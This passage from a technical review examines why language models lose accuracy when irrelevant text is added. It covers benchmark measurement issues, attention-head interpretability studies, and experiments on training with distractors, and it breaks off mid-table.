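Measuring accuracy drops in percentage points favors weak models, which affects GSM-Symbolic's claim that newer models declined more than older ones. The claim is often true in percentage points. GPT-4o lost 31.8 points, while the small model Gemma2b lost only 3.5. But Gemma2b solved only 8.2% of the problems to begin with, so its relative drop was 43%, compared with 34% for GPT-4o.

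If a test is too easy, models of different ability get the same accuracy on the problems without distractors. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), a review from mathematics education, tested five OpenAI models on 287 word problems. The most recent ones, up to GPT-5, solved the standard problems almost perfectly. Two models that both score 95% on such problems may still differ greatly in ability, and adding a distractor may only make the problems hard enough to reveal that difference.

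GSM-Symbolic contains evidence of this. Besides the no-op set, it has a harder set in which each problem has two extra clauses that do matter. These are the scores of its four OpenAI models, all from 2024:

| Model | Clean | Two extra relevant clauses | No-op clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

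On the clean problems, all four models score within about three points of one another. GPT-4o-mini is 22 points behind o1-preview on the harder problems, which contain no distractor, and 23 points behind on problems with a no-op clause. The four models rank in the same order on both sets. These results suggest that the two models were never equally able, although the clean and no-op scores alone would make them seem to differ only in their sensitivity to irrelevant information. Four models are too few to prove a general rule, but a comparison of "otherwise similar" models should use clean problems that are hard enough to show differences in ability.

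A test can also hide a model's sensitivity if it is so easy that the model scores near the maximum even when irrelevant information is added. Golsefid found that irrelevant sentences did not lower Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy on GSM8K problems. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), a set of Bangla problems for grades 6 to 8, the same model and the older DeepSeek V3 lost accuracy as the number of irrelevant details rose from one to four. The two tests differ in language, difficulty and number of distractors, so the comparison does not show which of these exposed Gemini's weakness.

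### Sampling error

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR Blogposts article by Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, applies standard significance tests to the GSM-Symbolic results. One of the original claims was that models do worse when only the names and numbers in a problem change. When Ivanova and colleagues analyzed each model separately, only 3 of the 25 did significantly worse on the changed problems, and one did significantly better.

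Mirzadeh and colleagues reached a different result because they treated each model's score on the 100 original problems as exact. In a later version of their paper, they defend this choice, arguing that someone who truly understands a problem should solve every version of it, so chance should play almost no part. They accept that the differences are not significant under the assumptions of Ivanova's group. Those assumptions seem more realistic for these models, which sometimes make plain arithmetic errors.

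Some of the changed problems were also harder. In the paper's example template, a child has between 100 and 500 toys, compared with 62 in the original problem. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reanalyzed 20 of the open models and confirmed that the numbers tended to be larger across the whole set of changed problems. After allowing for some templates being harder than others, it found a significant change in accuracy in 8 of the 20 models. The larger numbers accounted for the change in 4 of those 8.

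The no-op results hold up against this criticism, since Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse on the no-op problems. But a significance test can't show how a reader would understand the no-op clauses, so that question about the drops remains open.

Sampling error matters more for comparisons between models. GPT-4o scored 63.1% on the no-op problems and o1-mini scored 66.0%. Each score is an average over 50 versions of the test, but all the versions come from the same 100 templates, so averaging doesn't remove the error from the choice of templates. With a different 100, either score might easily move by five points, so the 2.9-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference. The 14-point gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview is harder to attribute to chance.

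### Settings, providers and graders

Most researchers test commercial models through an online service, whose settings affect the results. Akimitsu did not turn reasoning on or off in any request, so each model ran in its default mode. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro produce reasoning tokens by default, but Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B do not, although Rodionov and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B as a reasoning model. Comparing GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7 in Akimitsu's data therefore partly compares their default settings.

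The average accuracy drop differed little by whether models reasoned by default. Models that did lost 11.4 points, those that could reason but did not by default lost 12.8, and those with no reasoning mode lost 13.9. The relative drops differ more, at 17%, 23% and 31%, because the models that reasoned had higher clean accuracy. But these groups contain different models, and most of those without a reasoning mode are older, so isolating the effect of the setting would require testing the same model with reasoning on and off.

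Limits on the length of an answer can cause larger errors. In a pilot run with a limit of 8,000 tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of space on three of six attempts because its reasoning counted toward the limit. Akimitsu raised the limit to 32,000 for the main study, but this was not enough for every model. OpenRouter, which carried the requests, passes them to independent companies that run the models and set their own limits. One company cut off DeepSeek R1 at about 4,000 tokens, while another allowed about 16,000.

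If a distractor makes a model reason for longer, a low output limit will cut off more answers in the distractor condition. Counting those answers as wrong would mistake an effect of the service's limit for sensitivity in the model. Akimitsu avoided companies with low limits where possible, retried incomplete answers, and left out the 133 that remained incomplete, which were spread evenly over the four versions of the problems. Leaving out the two problems with the most incomplete answers changed the average drop only from 12.3 to 12.8 points.

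Quantization is harder to check. It stores a model's parameters with fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run but slightly changes its output. Several companies that serve open-weight models through OpenRouter do this. Since the same companies served both versions of each problem, some of the effect should cancel out. But if lower precision makes a model more distractible, that extra distractibility would appear in Akimitsu's results as if it came from the model itself. This is one possible reason the open-weight models lost slightly more than the closed ones, but testing it requires running the same model at full and reduced precision.

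Graders appear to matter less. When Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the same sample of answers, the estimated effect of the irrelevant passage was 15.0 points with one and 15.2 with the other. The effect was about twice as large among answers graded by a fixed rule (21.0 points) as among those graded by a model (10.3). The two groups contain different kinds of answers, so this gap does not show that the model graders were too lenient, but the average drop does depend partly on the mix of answer types in the test.

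### The differences that remain

In school mathematics, the audit of the no-op clauses leaves almost nothing to explain for current models.

With long documents, large differences remain after the corrections, at least among the models of 2025. On MultihopRAG, adding hard negatives produced a 41-point gap between Gemini-2.5-Flash and gpt-oss-120b. The gap comes from a single dataset, so the harmonic mean doesn't affect it, and the two models' shared clean accuracy was well away from both floor and ceiling. It is still uncertain what the gap means, because a hard negative written to resemble the evidence might also contradict it, and the gap would then partly reflect which document each model relied on.

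Adding an unrelated document does not raise that problem. On the same dataset, a random document lowered DeepSeek-R1-0528's score by 29 points and gpt-oss-120b's by only three. The main doubt here is about how the models were served, because a low output limit could produce the same pattern if the extra document made DeepSeek reason for longer. Since the two gaps are open to different objections, faults in the test are unlikely to have produced both.

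The main evidence for the models of 2026 is still the range of 2 to 23 points among the strongest models in Akimitsu's experiment. Neither the graders nor the incomplete answers explain this range, although chance and default settings probably widened it. Ambiguous passages could have increased the average drop, but every model received the same passages. So if some models used a passage and others ignored it, the models must differ in how they handle such text, whether or not using it was a mistake.

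## How irrelevant text reaches the answer

Irrelevant text can change a model's answer in at least two ways. A single misleading clause can lead the model to plan the wrong calculation, and a large amount of text can weaken the influence of the few words that matter. Researchers have followed both effects inside open-weight models, where they can read and alter the numbers the model computes at each step. Outsiders can't do this with closed models such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, and none of the studies below does. The models studied are mostly small and nearly all date from 2025 or earlier, so the results show how distraction can work but may not hold for the newest models.

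Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers, called a state, for each one. A stack of layers adjusts these states one layer at a time. Attention heads copy information from one token's state to another's, which lets the model connect "she" with "Janet". Feed-forward networks work on each token's state separately. After the last layer, the state of the final token determines what the model writes next.

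Only attention moves information between tokens, so an irrelevant sentence can affect the answer only through attention heads, which is why every study of distraction finds attention involved. Studies can add to this by identifying which heads are responsible, at which layers, and whether they differ between models.

### Four stages of a word problem

Qu and Gomes examined Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. They propose that it solves a word problem in four stages, each complete by a particular layer. For Janet's ducks, the stages are:

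- Schema abstraction, by layer 22. The names and the story drop out, leaving the relations: x eggs arrive each day, y and z get used up, and the rest sell at price u.
- Operation planning, by layer 36. The model forms the plan (x - y - z) × u.
- Operand binding, at layer 40. The numbers 16, 3, 4 and 2 take their places in the plan.
- Computation, by layer 80. The model works out the result, 18.

To find these boundaries, Qu and Gomes took 1,200 problems that Llama had solved without writing out its steps and recorded, at every layer, the state of the token just before the answer. Some problems shared an outline and differed only in details such as the numbers. The states for problems with different outlines moved apart at layers 22 and 36, while those for problems with the same outline stayed similar until layer 40. This would be expected if the numbers reach this token only at layer 40.

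They also trained probes, simple classifiers used to detect a particular fact from a state. Before layer 22, a probe was 78% accurate at detecting whether a name from the story was present. At layer 22 its accuracy fell to 53%, close to guessing. The numbers in the problem became detectable at layer 40 (77%) and the final answer by layer 80 (93%).

A plan is harder to detect with probes, because many equivalent formulas solve the same problem and a classifier needs one correct label. For this stage Qu and Gomes used activation patching. They ran the model on two prompts, copied states from one run into the other at a chosen layer, and checked how the output changed. If copying the states of the problem text changes the answer, the model was still drawing information from that text; if not, it had already extracted the information it uses.

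Qu and Gomes copied the states of the problem text between paired problems and scored the effect on the answer, with 1.00 as the full effect. When the problems differed only by an extra step, the effect was 1.00 before layer 22 but only 0.21 by layer 36. When they differed only in their numbers, the effect was still 0.62 at layer 39 and then fell to 0.26 at layer 40. The model therefore seems to work out which operations to perform before it takes in the numbers.

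### Where the no-op clause causes the error

Suppose Janet's problem includes the bulk discount that no customer can get, and the model answers $15.30. It might have misread the story, planned an unnecessary step, put a number in the wrong place or made an arithmetic mistake. Patching can help tell these possibilities apart.

Qu and Gomes took problems that Llama got wrong because of a no-op clause and paired each with a version it got right, in which a harmless clause replaced the misleading one. They copied Llama's internal states for the problem text from the successful run into the failed one. Across 346 pairs, copying had its full effect (1.00) up to layer 22, but only 0.10 of that effect by layer 36. The error therefore arose between those layers, while the model was planning its operations. If it had planned correctly and then put a number in the wrong place, copying should have kept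 helping until about layer 40. In Janet's case, this would mean that the model planned an extra multiplication for the discount, then filled in the 15% and calculated $15.30 without making another mistake.

The experiment needs the harmless filler clause because the original problem is shorter, so its tokens would not line up with those of the altered problem. Even if they did, a successful rescue might only mean that the model did better with fewer words or without an extra number. The filler clause was as long as the no-op clause and contained the same number, so only the wording around the number differed. Qu and Gomes repeated the test on 305 pairs using filler without digits, and the effect again collapsed between layers 22 and 36.

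Qu and Gomes created their own no-op clauses by having Claude Opus 4.7 propose three for each template and a person choose one that was plausible but had no bearing on the answer. They checked a sample of the resulting problems by hand but did not have outsiders audit them for ambiguity, so some of the "wrong" plans may follow from a reasonable reading. That would change how many of these answers count as failures, but not the finding about where the clause acts, since someone who believed the discount applied would also plan a different calculation.

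### The heads that make the plan

To identify the heads involved, Qu and Gomes looked for the first sentence in each wrong solution that used a number from the no-op clause. They then calculated how much the information each head copied from the clause raised or lowered the probability of that sentence's first token. This calculation, a form of attribution, identified 163 heads between layers 23 and 36 that made the wrong step more likely and 134 that made it less likely.

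Attribution alone doesn't prove that a head matters, so Qu and Gomes also changed the strength of the heads' output. When they doubled the output of the 134 opposing heads, Llama solved 51% of the problems it had previously got wrong. It solved only 19% when they doubled the output of a similar number of random heads from other layers, so the opposing heads clearly matter. But many of these failures must be close calls, since almost any disturbance can reverse some of them.

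Doubling the output of the 163 heads that favored the wrong step also helped, correcting 33% of the failures. This doesn't fit a simple division into heads that help and heads that hurt. Qu and Gomes explain that attribution covers only what a head copies from the clause, whereas doubling its output also strengthens everything else it does, including useful planning.

Switching the heads off shows how much they contribute to useful planning. Of the problems that Llama normally solved, it still solved 47% with the opposing heads off, 6% with the favoring heads off and 2% with both groups off. With the same number of random heads off, it still solved 98%. Two annotators read 60 failed solutions from each condition without knowing which heads had been off. They classified 91% of the failures with the planning heads off as planning errors, compared with 10% of the failures with random heads off.

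In one of these problems, fog spreads over a city 42 miles wide and advances 3 miles every 398 minutes, so it needs 14 x 398 = 5,572 minutes to reach the far side. With random heads turned off, Llama chose the right steps but made a small arithmetic error and answered 5,570. With the planning heads turned off, it never multiplied by the width of the city and answered 398.

The attention heads that respond to the misleading clause are also used to plan the correct calculation, so deleting them would not fix the problem. They make up more than a quarter of the heads in those layers, so they are not a small, separate mechanism.

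### Sentences with nothing to calculate

Text can interfere even when, unlike a no-op clause, it suggests neither a calculation nor an answer. In one example, *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measures the score a model gives to "Berlin" as the next word after "The capital of Germany is". Each point of this score multiplies a word's weight by about 2.7. Putting "Computers are useful" before the prompt lowered the score by 1.1 points. A slightly longer sentence about computers and mathematical simulations lowered it by 2.3 points, almost as much as the 2.6-point drop caused by the false statement that the capital of Germany is Munich.

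The model's information about Germany remained intact in that word's state. The score for "Berlin" fell mainly because some heads copied less from the question to the end of the prompt. A head has a fixed amount of attention to distribute, so attention to the sentence about computers leaves less for "capital" and "Germany". The same heads also copied content from the irrelevant sentence, which made words related to computers more likely but had almost no direct effect on the score for "Berlin".

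Kukreja and colleagues then chose about ten of each model's heads, roughly 1%, that showed this pattern strongly and did not also retrieve useful evidence. They blocked these heads from reading the added text. They had selected the heads using simple factual questions, but blocking them also recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors on four other tasks. The figure was 58.5% on GSM-IC and 48.5% on HotpotQA, whose questions require evidence from two passages. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B, all from 2023 and 2024.

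Blocking 20 heads, including some that retrieve evidence, recovered only 30.5%. The method also requires someone to mark the irrelevant part of the prompt, which a distracted model fails to identify. It is more useful as evidence of what causes the errors than as a practical way to prevent them.

The same ten heads mattered on very different tasks, so part of each model's sensitivity seems to be general. Some of the 43% of the loss that remained after the block may be specific to each task, which would fit the shifting rankings on NoisyBench.

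### How a large amount of text weakens attention

A head gives every token a score and then uses a function called softmax to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose that one relevant token scores d points higher than each of n irrelevant ones. Its share of the attention is

share = e^d / (e^d + n)

where e is about 2.718. If d is 5, e^d is about 148. With 100 irrelevant tokens, the relevant one receives 148/248, or about 0.60 of the attention. With 10,000 it receives 148/10,148, or about 0.015. To keep a share of 0.60 among 10,000 irrelevant tokens, it would need a score advantage of 9.6 instead of 5.

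This calculation makes length look very harmful, but it assumes that all irrelevant tokens have the same low score. An irrelevant token that scores as high as the relevant one takes as much attention as 148 of the low-scoring ones. Adding just ten such tokens to the original 100 would reduce the relevant token's share from 0.60 to 0.09. Length and resemblance can therefore both reduce that share, and only experiments can show which matters more in practice. A model also has many heads, so a small share in one need not lead to a wrong answer.

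*The First Drop of Ink* uses the same formula to predict the effect of replacing filler with hard negatives while the length stays fixed. If a hard negative attracts r times as much attention as ordinary filler, and hard negatives make up a share p of a long context, then attention on the correct passage is roughly proportional to 1 / (1 + p(r - 1)). With r = 33, replacing the first tenth of the filler cuts that attention by 76%. Replacing the other nine tenths cuts it by only another 21 percentage points, because only 24% of the original attention remains by then.

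Accuracy followed a similar curve in contexts of about 128,000 tokens. When Qwen2.5-7B answered a set of factual questions with repeated sentences as filler, the first tenth of the hard negatives caused 58% of the total drop in accuracy, compared with the 10% expected if each did equal damage. A search tool that removes half of the misleading pages may therefore improve the answers very little.

### Separating length from content

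Longer prompts usually contain more distracting content, so the effects of length and distraction are hard to separate. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* that length is harmful by itself. They split short problems into evidence and a question, then put up to 30,000 tokens of padding between them. The models they tested date from early 2025 or before, so the individual scores are out of date.

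With irrelevant text as padding, Llama-3.1-8B could still reproduce the evidence and question exactly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on these problems fell by 24.2%. Du and colleagues then replaced the padding with blank spaces and, in a further test, masked it. Masking hides the padding from attention but keeps the evidence and the question the same distance apart. With 30,000 masked tokens, accuracy on GSM8K still fell by 19.6 percentage points for Llama and 15.1 for Mistral-7B.

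Masked tokens receive no attention, so they don't count toward n in the softmax formula. If masking is a fair test of length, something other than diluted attention must cause these losses.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, gives good reasons to doubt that masking irrelevant text is a fair test. Liu's prompts include a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model has to give the code. Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96% to 99% of the time with 32,000 tokens of neutral filler visible, but only 48% to 54% of the time when Liu masked the filler, so the masking itself must cause a problem. Liu suggests that it creates long gaps between token positions, of a kind the model never encountered in training.

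Padding multiple-choice questions with 4,096 tokens of blank space also lowered the same model's accuracy, from 59.1% to 36.0%, while ordinary filler lowered it only to 57.5%.

These results weaken two of the three tests by Du and colleagues, but not the one with ordinary text. Liu's main task only requires a model to find a fact, and the comparison on multiple-choice questions stops at 4,096 tokens. On problems that need extended reasoning, ordinary text still reduces the accuracy of newer models, as Shakespeare passages did for Qwen3.5-27B. Attention may not fully explain this effect, because Rodionov and colleagues found that a few hundred added tokens could shorten that model's reasoning by 18%, and longer prompts could shorten it by 50%.

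When Liu replaced the neutral filler with statements in the same form as the evidence, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. But almost all of the drop came from statements that gave a different code for the river. These contradict the evidence, so they are not distractors in the sense used here, and even a careful reader could not tell which code was right. Liu's five models scored 97% to 100% in prompts of up to 2,048 tokens that contained no contradiction, but between 25% and 52% when there was at least one.

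*Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) gives cleaner evidence that text resembling the question can do harm even when it contradicts nothing and adds no length. It tests models on questions about retrieved passages, using only distractor passages that do not contain the answer. Replacing the passages that best matched the question with weaker matches helped the models recover correct answers, although the number of passages stayed the same and the total length barely changed.

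A test with images gave similar results. *Back to the Question* (2026) replaced distracting images with black ones of the same size. Averaged over several benchmarks, the content of the distracting images accounted for 69% to 81% of the accuracy loss in three models, and input length accounted for the rest. Length appeared to matter more on one benchmark.

*The First Drop of Ink* concludes that filtering out documents helps mainly by shortening the context. Its formula suggests that if a filter misses a few hard negatives, those few still take most of the attention, so removing the others barely reduces the competition for it. The finding is about imperfect filters, so it does not show that the documents' content is unimportant.

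### Attention and wrong answers

If distractors cause errors by taking attention from the evidence, a model should attend more to the distractor when it answers incorrectly. Lee and colleagues tested this in Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model from 2025. They used very simple problems, such as counting a cat and a dog, and added irrelevant probabilities about the animals' weights. The model attended much more to the irrelevant text when it answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly.

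Liu measured how much attention remained on the evidence in 126,473 trials. Depending on the model, that amount explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much the added text reduced the probability of the correct answer, while length explained 2% to 8%. But in prompts without contradictory statements, attention explained only 2% to 10%, so the strong relationship mostly reflects how these models handle conflicting evidence.

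Both results are correlations. A model might attend to a distractor because its reasoning has already gone wrong, or to rule the distractor out. The experiment by Kukreja and colleagues is stronger evidence of causation because accuracy improved when they stopped certain heads from attending to the distractor.

A model's attention can also become diluted as its own reasoning grows longer, but Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) estimate in *The Deterministic Horizon* that this dilution accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors on puzzles that require exact tracking.

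### Could architecture explain the differences between models?

Models might differ because their heads respond to misleading clauses in different proportions. Qu and Gomes repeated their analysis on two other models from 2024, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-14B. The same four stages appeared, and the no-op clause again caused its error during planning. The heads were less consistent:

| Model | Accuracy drop with no-op clause | Heads opposing the wrong step | Heads favoring it | Failures corrected by doubling opposing heads | By doubling random heads |
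|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17 points | 134 | 163 | 51% | 19% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30 points | 74 | 134 | 31% | 22% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 16 points | 122 | 118 | 26% | 21% |

The more opposing heads a model had for each favoring one, the less accuracy it lost, with Gemma losing the most and Qwen the least. This is the order expected if sensitivity depends on the balance between heads, but three models would fall into it by chance one time in six. The models also differ in size and ability. Although Qu and Gomes count the rescue as a success in all three models, the gaps between opposing and random heads in Gemma and Qwen are smaller than their standard errors. A proper test would measure the heads of many models with similar clean accuracy and check whether the balance predicts the drop in accuracy.

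Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, found a sharper difference between three older models. They changed the names in GSM8K problems or rewrote the numbers, for example turning "$5" into "5 dollars", but did not use distractors. These changes turned correct answers wrong on 45.1% of problems for Mistral-7B, 33.5% for Llama-3-8B and 28.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. They then tried to repair 60 failures in each model by copying in states from the original problem, which worked for 43 of Llama's failures, three of Mistral's and none of Qwen's.

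Han and colleagues call this an architectural divide, but their comparison can't separate the effects of architecture and training. The three models have very similar architectures and come from companies with different training data and methods. The way the states were replaced also matters. Han and colleagues replaced only the states of the tokens that differed between the two versions, while Qu and Gomes replaced the states of the whole problem text and found a similar pattern in all three of their models, including a larger Qwen2.5. Han and colleagues' result still shows that models of similar size can fail in different ways internally, and that a repair that works in one may be useless in another.

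Some developers change how attention works. Sliding-window attention limits how many earlier tokens each token can attend to, usually in only some layers. Sparse attention restricts a head to a selection of tokens. Differential attention calculates two sets of weights and subtracts one from the other, which should cancel some of the attention that both give to irrelevant text. Each could raise the relevant token's share in the softmax formula. Liu predicts that methods for sharpening attention will help most when they keep the share on the evidence above the point where a model begins to fail, which was about 0.35 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. None of these studies tests that prediction. Testing it would require training models that differ only in their attention.

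NoisyBench provides some evidence that architecture alone doesn't explain why models differ. On MultihopRAG, adding a random document lowered DeepSeek-R1-0528's score far more than gpt-oss-120b's. Lee and colleagues found the reverse on the survival questions, where gpt-oss's score fell sharply and DeepSeek's stayed perfect. The random documents came from the same source for every dataset, so if one architecture were generally better at coping with extra text, the same model should have done better on both tasks. Architecture may still contribute, but it can't account for this reversal without some further difference in how the models handle the two tasks.

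Training on longer texts is another possible cause, and one small experiment comes closer to isolating it. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) compares versions of a model that classifies text instead of writing it. On a test of positive and negative opinions, adding 300 tokens of neutral text on the same topic lowered the released version's score from 100% to 84%. The score of a version trained further on short texts fell from 100% to 45%. A version trained on longer texts still scored 73% with 800 tokens of neutral text, though only 44% when the added text resembled the inputs of the model's other tasks. Because these are all versions of the same model, the large gap between them comes from training.

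## Training data: whether models have learned to leave information out

When a school problem states a number, the solution usually uses it. A model trained on many such problems may not have learned to leave any numbers out. If developers' training data differ in how often problems include an unneeded number, models that are equally accurate on problems without irrelevant information could react very differently when it is added.

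### Two rules that give the same answers

A baker makes 12 rolls and sells 5. How many rolls remain? A model could follow the rule "use all the numbers" or the rule "use the numbers needed to answer the question". Both give 12 - 5 = 7, so training on this problem doesn't favor either rule.

Now suppose the baker makes 12 rolls and 3 cakes, and sells 5 rolls. The rule "use the numbers needed" still gives 7 rolls left, but "use all the numbers" might give 12 + 3 - 5 = 10. The two rules can give different answers only when a problem contains a distractor, such as the cakes, so clean accuracy would be the same under either. If no training problem contains a distractor, the data do not determine which rule the model learns, which is called underspecification.

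### How often problems contain something unneeded

The argument holds only if nearly every training problem uses all the information it states, which is true of some public test sets but not others. *Instructing Large Language Models to Identify and Ignore Irrelevant Conditions* (2024) reports irrelevant conditions in 6.2% of the problems in GSM8K, 3.8% of a sample of the competition problems in MATH, and none of the simple algebra problems in SingleEq. The share is much higher in two other sets of elementary problems, at 30.9% in AddSub and 36.7% in SVAMP.

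Results on GSM8K rule out the strictest version of the hypothesis, that models always use every number in a problem. About one GSM8K problem in 16 includes a number the solution doesn't need, so a model that always used every number could not score much above 94%. Models that solve nearly all of these problems must sometimes leave a number out. They may follow a looser rule, such as using a number unless something clearly marks it as out of place.

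An error by Gemma 3 12B, an open model from 2025, fits the looser rule. *DAGGER* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar, 2026) added distractors to school math problems in Bangla. In one problem, Jean has 30 lollipops, eats 2 and packs the rest in bags of 2, so she fills 14 bags. The added text says a store was selling 50 more, Jean's sister has 18, and a friend eats 3 a day. Gemma's solution labeled the friend's lollipops irrelevant but added the store's and the sister's to Jean's, which gave an answer of 48 bags.

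Al Nazi and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to count unneeded quantities in 3,000 training problems. Half came from SOMADHAN, a set of Bangla word problems, and half from a Bangla translation of NuminaMath-CoT, a public collection of math problems with worked solutions. The count averaged 0.21 per problem, so at most about one problem in five contained any. Their test problems contained about 2.7 unneeded quantities each.

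Models may not learn to leave information out if only a small share of their training examples require it. *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021) studied a similar problem in older models that answered questions about a passage. Its synthetic training sets mixed questions that a shortcut could solve with questions that required comprehension. The models learned the shortcut questions earlier, and a high share of these questions made it harder for them to learn comprehension later in training.

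### A model trained from scratch

To test whether ordinary training can teach a model to leave information out, researchers need to control everything the model has seen. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) did this by training a small model from scratch on computer-generated problems. The model used the design of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and had about 100 million parameters.

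Each problem defines up to 20 quantities, or 28 in a harder version, many of them in terms of one another. The sentences come in random order, and the question asks for one quantity. The solutions in the training data contain only the steps that the answer requires. Suppose a problem states that X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and asks for Y. The solution calculates X = 5 and Y = 7 and leaves out E. Using all the numbers would mean calculating E as well, so that strategy does not fit these data.

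The trained model solved 99% of new problems of the same kind and almost never calculated an unneeded quantity. Ye and colleagues tested it on solution patterns they had kept out of training, so it had not memorized the solutions. The model learned how to choose the relevant quantities by training only on finished solutions, which did not explain the choice.

The model also selected the quantities it needed before writing any of its solution. Ye and colleagues used a probe on its internal state at the end of the question and could detect which quantities the answer required, with more than 99% accuracy on problems like those in training.

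The skill was less reliable when Ye and colleagues kept the text of a problem but asked about a different quantity, which produced combinations of text and question that were unusual in the training data. On the harder version, correct solutions then contained up to 0.44 unneeded quantities on average. The probe showed that the model's internal state had wrongly represented most of these quantities as necessary before the solution began. The no-op clause had a similar effect in Llama-3.3-70B, where the error also arose during planning.

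Models appear to learn to ignore irrelevant text more easily when it doesn't suggest a calculation. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) describes a model trained on addition problems surrounded by passages of Shakespeare. The model still learned to add, and its accuracy fell only slightly as the share of Shakespeare grew.

### Adding distractors one at a time

*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSM-DC, a test based on the problems of Ye and colleagues, with a chosen number of distractors. A program draws a graph in which each point is a quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. It marks the path of calculations that leads to the answer, then adds distractors, which may depend on quantities along that path but are never needed to calculate the answer. It then turns the graph into sentences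 and shuffles them.

In one problem, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, the Science Park has 1 more Zion Market than that, and the Arts Campus has 4 times as many meat markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. The task is to find the number of meat markets. There are 3 + 1 = 4 Zion Markets, so the number of meat markets is 4 x 4 = 16, and the test's final answer is the remainder after division by 5, which is 1. One distractor gives the number of T&T Supermarkets on another campus. Another defines the number of seafood supermarkets as the sum of all three quantities in the solution, which isn't needed for the answer but looks like the next step.

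Yang and colleagues mainly report step accuracy, which counts a solution as correct only if every step is right and no unneeded quantity appears. A solution can fail this measure and still reach the right final answer, and they note that final-answer accuracy fell less.

On five-step problems, increasing the number of distractors from one to fifteen lowered step accuracy from 43% to 19% for Grok-3-Beta and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1, both models from early 2025. Both lost 24 points, but GPT-4.1 lost 92% of its starting accuracy, compared with 56% for Grok-3-Beta. Yang and colleagues call GPT-4.1's decline steeper, which is true only in relative terms.

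They also report that distractors do more damage in longer problems. They describe the error rate as roughly proportional to m^δ, where m is the number of distractors and δ measures how fast errors grow. For Grok, δ rose from about 0.11 in two-step problems to 0.49 in five-step problems. The value of 0.49 does not fit the step accuracies above. It would multiply the error rate by 3.8 between one distractor and fifteen, but Grok's error rate rose only from 57% to 81%, which corresponds to a δ of about 0.13. The exponents are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect.

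### Training the same model on different distractors

Yang and colleagues then trained copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from 2024, on sets of 30,000 problems that differed in how many distractors they had. One set had none. The light set had up to two in the shortest problems and none in problems of 11 steps or more. The hard set had at least five in the shortest problems and at least three in the longest. A mixed set combined the levels. All training problems had at most 15 steps, and the researchers tested each copy on problems in that range and on problems with 16 to 22 steps. The table shows step accuracy in percent.

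| Distractors in training | Up to 15 steps, clean | Up to 15 steps, with distractors | 16 to 22 steps, clean | 16 to 22 steps, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 35.9 | 17.1 | 13.2 |
| Light | 67.3 | 64.8 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Medium | 69.4 | 65.8 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Hard | 82.3 | 78.0 | 19.9 | 18.6 |
| Mixed | 78.1 | 73.2 | 15.6 | 15.3 |

Two copies of the same model, one trained without distractors and the other on hard distractors, had almost the same accuracy on distractor-free problems of up to 15 steps: 82.0% and 82.3%. Adding distractors lowered the first copy's accuracy by 46 points and the second's by four. Training data alone can therefore produce the kind of gap seen between commercial models.

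The errors also fit the two-rules argument. In the training set without distractors, every solution uses every stated quantity. When the copy trained on this set was given problems with distractors, 64.1% of its solutions failed. In 58.7% of all its solutions, it included an unneeded quantity or left out a necessary dependency, so most of the failures were not just wrong arithmetic.

Training with light distractors nearly removed the accuracy drop within the training range but lowered clean accuracy by almost 15 points. On longer problems, the copy trained on them did worse than the copy trained without any. It was worse at long problems in general rather than more distractible, since it scored 7.1% on clean problems and 6.9% with distractors. Yang and colleagues do not explain why, and they report only one score for each training set, so chance in training could be responsible.

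Training on hard distractors gave the best results in every column, but even the copy trained on them fell below 20% accuracy on problems longer than any in training. It had learned to ignore distractors but not to handle longer solutions. The longer problems are also a weak test of distraction, because a third of those "with distractors" come from the light level, which has no distractors at that length, and another third have only one.

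These experiments used one small model and templated sentences, and the distractors in training were the same kind as in the test. Hard problems are also longer, so the copy trained on them processed more text, which may explain part of its advantage. *Cutting Through the Noise* (2024) reports a similar benefit from fine-tuning on pairs of word problems with and without irrelevant numbers. Lee and colleagues built a dataset, NoisyInstruct, for fine-tuning on noisy prompts. Neither shows that learning to ignore unneeded numbers would help a model ignore a misleading report or search result.

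### When the model can already tell the difference

A model may be able to identify irrelevant numbers and still use them. Al Nazi and colleagues had models write each solution as a graph in which every number carries a label saying whether it is a distractor. A program then calculates the answer from the graph. They compared this format with ordinary step-by-step solutions on MSVAMP, a set of elementary word problems, in Bangla. These are the results for Gemma 3 12B:

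| Method | Clean accuracy | With distractors | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
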